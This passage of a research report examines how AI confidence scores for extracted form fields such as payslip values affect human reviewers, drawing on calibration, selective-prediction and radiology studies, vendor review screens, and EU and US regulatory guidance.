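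The scores are perfectly calibrated. Of the 600 fields that score 0.40, 240 are right, and of the 400 that score 0.75, 300 are right. The reviewer's confidence is also informative, since 70% of the values they feel sure about are right, compared with 47% of the others. But when the reviewer feels sure about a value that scores 0.75, the value is usually wrong. These errors could be clearly printed totals taken from the wrong column, which look right to the reviewer and also get a high score.

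The best policy is to accept the two groups that are 90% right, in which only one source is confident, and reject the other two. This gives 860 correct decisions. But no rational person would accept a value when only one source is confident and reject it when both are, so the best they can do is accept all three groups in which at least one source is confident, which gives 820. Better calibration can't recover the other 40 correct decisions, because the scores are already calibrated.

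Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores aligned if the chance that a value is right never falls when the software's or the reviewer's confidence rises and the other doesn't fall. Calibrating the scores separately at each level of the reviewer's confidence, a form of multicalibration, is one way to align them. In the example, the software would then show 0.15 and 0.90 when the reviewer's confidence is low, and 0.90 and 0.30 when it is high. A reviewer who accepts every value above 0.5 would get all 860 right. If the scores are only approximately aligned, with an error of α, and correct decisions count as 1 and wrong ones as 0, they prove that the loss is at most 2.5 × α. An alignment error of 0.02 could therefore lower accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

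Aligning scores with the reviewer's confidence is difficult in practice because the software needs a measure of that confidence before it can show a score. Rating 1,000 fields in advance would take much of the time that the scores are supposed to save. It would also force the reviewer to look at every field first, which might help more than the aligned scores do.

To see how often the problem occurs, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people who dated paintings, recognised sarcasm, identified cities or predicted incomes with AI advice. The city task was the only one with nearly aligned scores and the only one in which people with advice outperformed the AI alone. In the painting task, the AI had an AUC of 0.87, while people had 0.73 alone and 0.82 with advice. These results fit the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, and the researchers advise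 caution because they did not compare aligned and misaligned scores within a task.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of one card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could change their guess. In three groups, the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards participants saw.

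When participants' first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. But alignment differed between these groups because participants had seen differently biased samples of cards, and a software company can change only the AI's scores. The researchers tested that kind of change with the fourth group, which saw cards with the same bias as the worst-aligned group but AI scores realigned using data from 302 other participants. Realignment cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that improvement was strong when the first guess had been the best one and weak when it hadn't.

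### Scores altered on purpose

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, an initial exploration, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) propose showing people deliberately inaccurate confidence scores. They used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people would respond to advice at each confidence level. They then altered the AI's scores to improve people's final answers, which meant showing more confidence than the AI's accuracy justified. The altered scores improved results in tests with hundreds of people on four tasks. However, the researchers counted people's confidence in their final answers as part of performance, along with accuracy, and a document reviewer does not benefit from extra confidence without extra accuracy.

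Another proposal corrects for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice from behavioural economics, people treat very high probabilities as lower than they are and very low ones as higher. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use its standard formula for the perceived probability,

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

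with γ set to 0.71, a value estimated for people in the US. By this formula, a stated 90% feels like about 79%. To make people feel 79%, the screen should therefore show about 90%.

Nizri and colleagues tested this on forecasts of rain and of loan repayment. Participants saw uncalibrated scores, calibrated scores, either kind with the correction for perception, or a control version with random outcomes. In the rain task, 150 people, 30 for each kind of score, said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity after seeing each forecast. Calibration cut the model's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but Nizri and colleagues conclude that calibration alone was not enough. People's decisions followed the predictions most closely when the scores were calibrated and corrected for perception. The kind of score made no apparent difference to how much people said they trusted the model.

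People can follow a prediction more closely without making better decisions. Participants in the rain task had no other information, so following the forecast was their only sensible strategy, but a payslip reviewer can also check the document. By the same formula, a stated 97% feels like about 90%, so the screen would show 0.97 for a value with a 10% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who skips everything above 0.95 would then not check that field.

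Inflated scores also make people follow the software more often, which does harm when the people are more accurate than the software, as reviewers who check the payslip usually are. Even in the city task, where the AI was slightly better than people alone, inflating the scores by 10 points reduced the benefit of its advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted their changes to people's behaviour, which may explain why those changes worked better than a uniform increase. A company would need similar data on its own reviewers' behaviour, and would have to collect it again if the reviewers or the documents changed.

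Altering the confidence shown to users also raises ethical objections. Fregosi and colleagues argue that it may work as a nudge in simple settings but can increase automation bias in high-stakes work, where users can't see the mismatch. Li and colleagues warn that someone with an interest in the outcome could use the technique to steer people into decisions that harm them, and call for an industry standard. In lending, a vendor with a target for fast approvals would have a reason to show high scores.

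Feedback would limit how long altering the scores works. Participants in the dot experiment largely cancelled out a shift in the scores within 50 trials, so reviewers who regularly learn about their mistakes would probably come to discount inflated scores too. Without feedback, the effect could last much longer, but reviewers would have no way to tell that the scores were wrong.

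## Showing scores to reviewers or using them only for routing

A company can hide the scores from reviewers and use them only for routing, so that the software picks the fields a person checks. Reviewers then can't misinterpret the scores. Flags also can't make them neglect the unflagged fields, but only because nobody looks at those fields.

### Four results from one batch

The example batch has 1,000 fields and 40 errors, 24 of them flagged. The table uses the same catch rates as before. Without flags, reviewers catch 80% of all errors. With flags, they catch 90% of the flagged errors and either 70% or 30% of the rest. A reviewer who gets only the flagged fields also catches 90% of the errors in them.

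| Design | Fields shown | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every field, no marks | 1,000 | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| Every field, with flags, mild loss of attention | 1,000 | 32.8 | 7.2 |
| Every field, with flags, severe loss of attention | 1,000 | 26.4 | 13.6 |
| Only the flagged fields | 100 | 21.6 | 18.4 |

Routing leaves more than twice as many errors as full review without marks, but needs a tenth of the reading.

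However, reviewers don't always read every field they are shown. Suppose they read everything on the unmarked screen, and the severe loss comes entirely from skipping. A fall in the catch rate from 80% to 30% would then mean they read only about 338 of the 900 unflagged fields when flags are shown. A company that routed the 100 flagged fields and a random 338 of the others to reviewers would also catch 26.4 errors with the same amount of reading. But it would know which 562 fields nobody had checked, whereas the screen with flags could record all 1,000 as confirmed.

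### Spending 300 checks

Designs are easier to compare when they use the same amount of labour. Suppose the company can pay for 300 checks and the scores are those from the recalibration example. In that example, the 200 fields that scored just above the flagged ones contain 9 errors, and the remaining 700 contain 7. Reviewers catch 90% of errors in flagged fields and 80% in all others.

| Fields checked | Errors caught | Errors left |
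|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 9.6 | 30.4 |
| 100 flagged, 200 of the others at random | 24.4 | 15.6 |
| The 300 with the lowest scores | 28.8 | 11.2 |
| The 250 with the lowest scores, 50 of the others at random | 27.5 | 12.5 |

Checking the lowest scores first catches the most errors, but the company then learns nothing about the other 700 fields. Moving 50 checks to a random sample catches about 1.3 fewer errors per batch. After 20 batches, the sample would have 1,000 fields and about 12 errors, enough for a rough estimate of how often high-scoring fields are wrong.

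The company could mix the sample into the same queue as the flagged fields, without labelling either. About one field in ten in that queue would be wrong, compared with one in 81 if reviewers got the sample separately, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. But reviewers would no longer know which fields were flagged. If they caught 80% of the errors in those fields instead of 90%, 2.4 more errors would remain in the batch.

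How many fields are worth checking depends on what an error costs. Checking a flagged field catches an error 21.6% of the time, so it is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than about 5 times as much as a check. The threshold rises to 28 times for the next 200 fields and 125 times for the last 700. At 10 cents a check, checking even those last fields is worthwhile if an average error costs more than $12.50. It makes sense to route by type of field as well as by score, because a wrong bank account number probably costs more than that and a misspelt street name probably doesn't.

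These sums assume that every check takes the same time. But checking one field on each of 300 payslips takes longer than checking 300 fields across 25 payslips, because the reviewer has to open 300 images instead of 25.

### When people know that the AI has deferred

The comparison also assumes that people check a routed item as they would any other. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this with wildlife-camera photographs from the Serengeti. In selective prediction, an AI answers the cases it can handle and defers the others to a person. Here the AI classified photographs by whether they contained an animal, and it deferred when its score fell within a middle range. The researchers chose that range to maximize the accuracy of the final answers while deferring about 1% of images.

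The researchers recruited 198 people online and gave each of them 80 deferred images. Participants saw a message that the AI had deferred with 20 of the images, its prediction with another 20, both with 20, and neither with the last 20. The researchers assigned images to these four groups at random. The percentages in the second row are calculated from the published averages.

| Share of images judged correctly | Deferral message | No deferral message |
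|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 61.9% | 58.4% |
| Prediction shown | 59.0% | 56.5% |

The message helped, and the prediction did harm. Both effects were statistically significant.

The researchers chose images so that the AI was right about exactly half of them. Compared with seeing neither message, seeing only the prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points on the images the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. Bondi and colleagues' explanation is that people without help already agreed with the AI on 70% of the images it got right, so a correct prediction could change fewer answers than a wrong one.

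With effects of that size, showing the prediction helps only if the AI is correct on more than 63% of the deferred cases (8.7 / (8.7 + 5.1)). In the full test set, it was correct on 58% of them. In the example batch, 76% of flagged values are correct, so showing the value would help if the effects were the same size. Both effects should be smaller on a payslip, though, because a reviewer who can read the number has little need to guess.

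Bondi and colleagues believe the deferral message made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult image. Participants may also have looked less carefully at images without the message, assuming the AI was sure about them, because they saw both kinds in the same session and didn't know that the AI had deferred every image. The 3.5-point difference would then combine a gain on marked images with a loss on unmarked ones. The experiment couldn't separate the two because it had no group that saw only unmarked images.

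The message also matters much less than the choice of which images to defer. The AI deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images. Its answers were correct for about 97.8% of the rest, which leaves roughly 3,300 errors that nobody would review. An extra 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on the deferred images would correct about 45 errors. The system would, however, cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to at most 3.

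### Withholding some predictions from a page

A system can show some of a payslip's values and withhold others. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested a similar arrangement with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read the records of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of these, and each condition had its own treatment.

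Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. One group saw the AI's prediction for all three causes. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with the message "the model defers to you". Clinicians in this group had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

| For the predictions chosen for withholding | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
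|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment missed when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

About 11% of these predictions were right, so clinicians who were shown them mostly saw wrong advice. Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to the level without AI, but clinicians still missed needed treatments significantly more often than without AI. Their overall accuracy was 7 points lower than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

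Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have assumed the condition was absent because the AI didn't mention it. Or the causes the AI listed may have come to mind more easily than the ones it left out. Both problems could occur with a form. Reviewers might take an empty overtime field among a dozen completed ones to mean that the payslip lists no overtime. A company that withholds doubtful values should at least make reviewers type something, even "none", before saving.

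Clinicians who had used decision-support software before missed treatments at a rate 2 points above the level without AI, compared with 13 points above it for the others. Experience with such software may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference in missed treatments between the two groups was significant.

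The comparison with no AI has weaknesses. Those cases always came first, so tiredness could account for some of the change, and the researchers discovered after data collection that the survey had a problem in how it selected the first cases. The study also unrealistically withheld every wrong prediction, so clinicians never saw the equivalent of a confident error among the predictions that remained. It therefore can't show whether they would have checked those predictions less carefully.

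The two experiments seem to disagree about whether a deferral message helps, but this may be because their baselines differ. The clinicians treated their first patients before they had heard of the AI, which is close to a baseline with no messages at all. Bondi and colleagues compared showing the message with omitting it in a session where other images had one. Part of the benefit in the wildlife experiment may therefore come from people doing worse on images without a message.

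### Assigning each case to a person or to the AI

A company can also assign each case to either the software or a person, who never sees the software's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues compared this with assisted work in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (2023), an experiment with professional radiologists. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, describes 227 radiologists who gave probabilities of disease for 324 chest X-rays. They worked with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. In one part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw the same patient twice.

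On average, the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate, but the clinical history did. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading. They concluded that unless training or a better design can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

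Reviewers of payslips can also easily make the mistake of treating the software's reading as independent of their own, which makes them much too sure when the two agree. Suppose a reviewer reads smudged digits correctly 90% of the time and the software 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and there are only two plausible digits, the odds that a reading they agree on is right are 171 to 1. But if the reviewer also misreads every digit that the software misreads, they agree on a right reading 90% of the time and on a wrong one 5% of the time, so the odds are only 18 to 1.

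On a form, giving a case to the software alone means accepting the value automatically. Giving it to a person alone means blind entry, where the reviewer types the value from the image without seeing the software's value. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* assumes that a radiologist costs the same with or without AI help. That wouldn't hold for forms, because typing a value takes longer than confirming one.

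The radiologists' results also can't show which is better for forms, because most numbers on a payslip are easier to read than an X-ray. For a payslip, the advantage of blind entry is that the reviewer has to look at the image.

How much people rely on an AI may also change over months or years, which short experiments can't show. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. When the software found no clot, they agreed 97% of the time.

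The fall could mean that radiologists had learned when to trust the software, or that they had stopped checking it. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the period, which would have left less time for checking. Agreement rates can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't show whether the radiologist or the software was right. Some radiologists rejected half of the reported clots and others almost none, a variation similar to that between individual readers in the X-ray experiment with boxes.

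### Marks on request

Reviewers can also check the data themselves before seeing the software's result. Hupse, Samulski and colleagues (2013) tested a version of this approach in *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography*. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms with ordinary marks and again with marks that stayed hidden until the reader selected a place on the image. The software then showed whether it had found anything there and how suspicious it looked. Readers were more accurate with marks on request than unaided, while ordinary marks made no measurable difference.

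Hidden marks can't distract a reader from the rest of the image, but they also can't reveal a cancer the reader has overlooked, so the benefit must come from helping the reader judge places they already had doubts about. A payslip reviewer needs that help less, since a second look at the image settles most doubts. A reviewer who rightly suspected the misread overtime and requested its score would see 0.97, and could then accept the wrong value.

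Showing the flags after a complete first pass would suit forms better. In the example batch, a reviewer who reads all 1,000 fields without flags catches 32 errors and misses 8, of which 4.8 are in flagged fields. If the reviewer then sees the flags and finds half of those 4.8 errors on a second look, 5.6 errors remain, fewer than with any design in the first table. The second pass adds only about 80 checks, because the reviewer has already corrected 19 of the flagged fields.

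This works only if reviewers stay careful in the first pass. A reviewer who knows that flags will appear later may put off the difficult fields. If the catch rate in the first pass falls from 80% to about 71%, the second pass only makes up for the loss, and 8 errors remain, as before.

### What document systems do by default

Vendors' manuals describe which fields go to a human reviewer and what the reviewer sees. This is evidence of how vendors design review, but not of how many errors the review catches.

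| System | What reaches a person | Extracted value visible | Sign of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UiPath, classic screen | Every field | Yes | Percentage and colour |
| UiPath, compact screen | Every field, or only flagged ones | Yes | Flag, with the score on hover |
| Kofax | Uncertain characters, one after another | Yes | Yellow highlight |
| IBM Datacap | Every page, or only marked pages | Yes | Red characters |
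| Hyperscience | Low-confidence fields | Not specified | Not specified |
| Parashift | Extracted fields, framed on the image | Yes | None described |

Hyperscience, whose software reads forms, comes closest to using scores only for routing. Its *Field consistently goes to Supervision even though text is legible* (2024) explains why the software may keep sending a clearly written field to a "keyer", the person who verifies it. Usually, whoever set up the form drew too large a box around the field, and it includes table lines or printed text that lower the confidence score. Redrawing the box, or turning on an option that ignores printed text, solves the problem.

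Some false flags therefore come from how the form is set up, and they recur on every document with that layout. Raising the threshold to flag more errors would also produce more of these false flags, so a company should first look for flagged fields that reviewers almost never change. Correcting those layouts saves reviewers time without causing more errors to be missed, provided someone confirms that the unchanged values were right.

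*Viewer Highlighting*, from another extraction vendor, Parashift, describes frames that show where on the document the software found each value, rather than how doubtful the value is. An optional line connects the scrollbar to the active field. Users can highlight every field or only those in the section they are working on, and the active section always stands out more. The frames make it quicker to compare a value with its source without suggesting that any field is safer than another, but they don't help with a value taken from the wrong column. Another setting shows all the text that the software recognised on the page, which could help a reviewer notice a second overtime payment that the software didn't extract as a field.

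Every system in the table except possibly Hyperscience shows the reviewer the extracted value, so none of those systems provides blind entry as its normal review. The four displays with a sign of confidence combine showing confidence to reviewers with using it to choose fields for review, but software can use a score to choose fields without showing it.

### Arguments for showing the scores

Reviewers who see scores can decide what to check first. This is useful when they don't have time to check everything, and they also know things that the scores don't reflect, such as which employer has just changed its payslip. A company can get some of the same benefit by sorting the queue from lowest to highest score and hiding the numbers. Reviewers would soon notice that the later fields are usually right and might speed up, but the company could decide in advance where they should stop and would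 know which fields nobody had read.

Visible scores also let reviewers report that the scores are too high, for example when they find a plain misreading with a score of 0.97. If the scores are hidden, reviewers see only a wrong value. An analyst can still detect overconfidence by matching corrections with stored scores across thousands of fields, though the log won't include errors that reviewers missed. Individual reviewers are unlikely to notice the pattern, just as most people without help in the experiment with city photographs didn't notice that their AI was overconfident.

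A reviewer who approves a whole payslip is responsible even for fields the software did not show them, and may reasonably want to see the confidence scores for those fields. A better remedy than showing the scores is to store "accepted automatically" and "checked by a person" as different outcomes. The reviewer is then responsible only for the fields they saw, and anyone who uses the record later can tell which fields a person checked.

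### Arguments for hiding them

Hiding the scores should help keep the reviewer's judgement independent. Visible scores may shift the reviewer's confidence towards the software's, as seems to have happened in the income experiment.

But even when the score is hidden, the extracted value is still on the screen and can anchor reviewers, as the AI's wrong predictions did in the experiment on student grades. Hiding the score may therefore remove only the smaller influence. Blind entry removes both, but it is slow and creates errors of its own. If reviewers mistype one value in 100, blind entry of the whole batch would produce about 10 disagreements in fields that the software had read correctly, and someone would have to resolve each one. Blind entry is easier to justify for a few fields where errors are expensive, such as the bank account number, than for a whole payslip.

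Even without seeing scores, reviewers who receive only doubtful fields will work out that the fields are doubtful. This probably makes them more careful, as the deferral message may have done in the wildlife experiment, but they may also start to see errors that aren't there. If they wrongly changed 2% of the 76 correct values among the flagged fields, they would add about 1.5 errors to the record while removing 21.6. Mixing in a random sample of unflagged fields reduces this risk because reviewers can no longer assume that every field they receive is doubtful.

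Using hidden scores for routing suits a company that can check only a fraction of the fields and is willing to choose that fraction itself. If reviewers must read every field anyway, routing saves no work, and the remaining choice is whether to show them no flags, flags from the start, or flags after the first pass.

### Legal and supervisory requirements

Neither the EU AI Act nor US guidance on bank models specifies whether companies should show reviewers a confidence score. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of automation bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The trade association Leaseurope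 notes that the list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud. Extraction software might qualify for an exemption that the law firm Freshfields describes for narrow procedural tasks, such as turning unstructured data into structured data. But Freshfields adds that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued in May, a component of a larger system qualifies only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. On 17 April 2026, three US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance is not enforceable, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover extraction by a large language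 model. The regulators say that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for such tools. For the models it covers, including those from vendors, the guidance recommends comparing outputs with real outcomes and monitoring performance over time.
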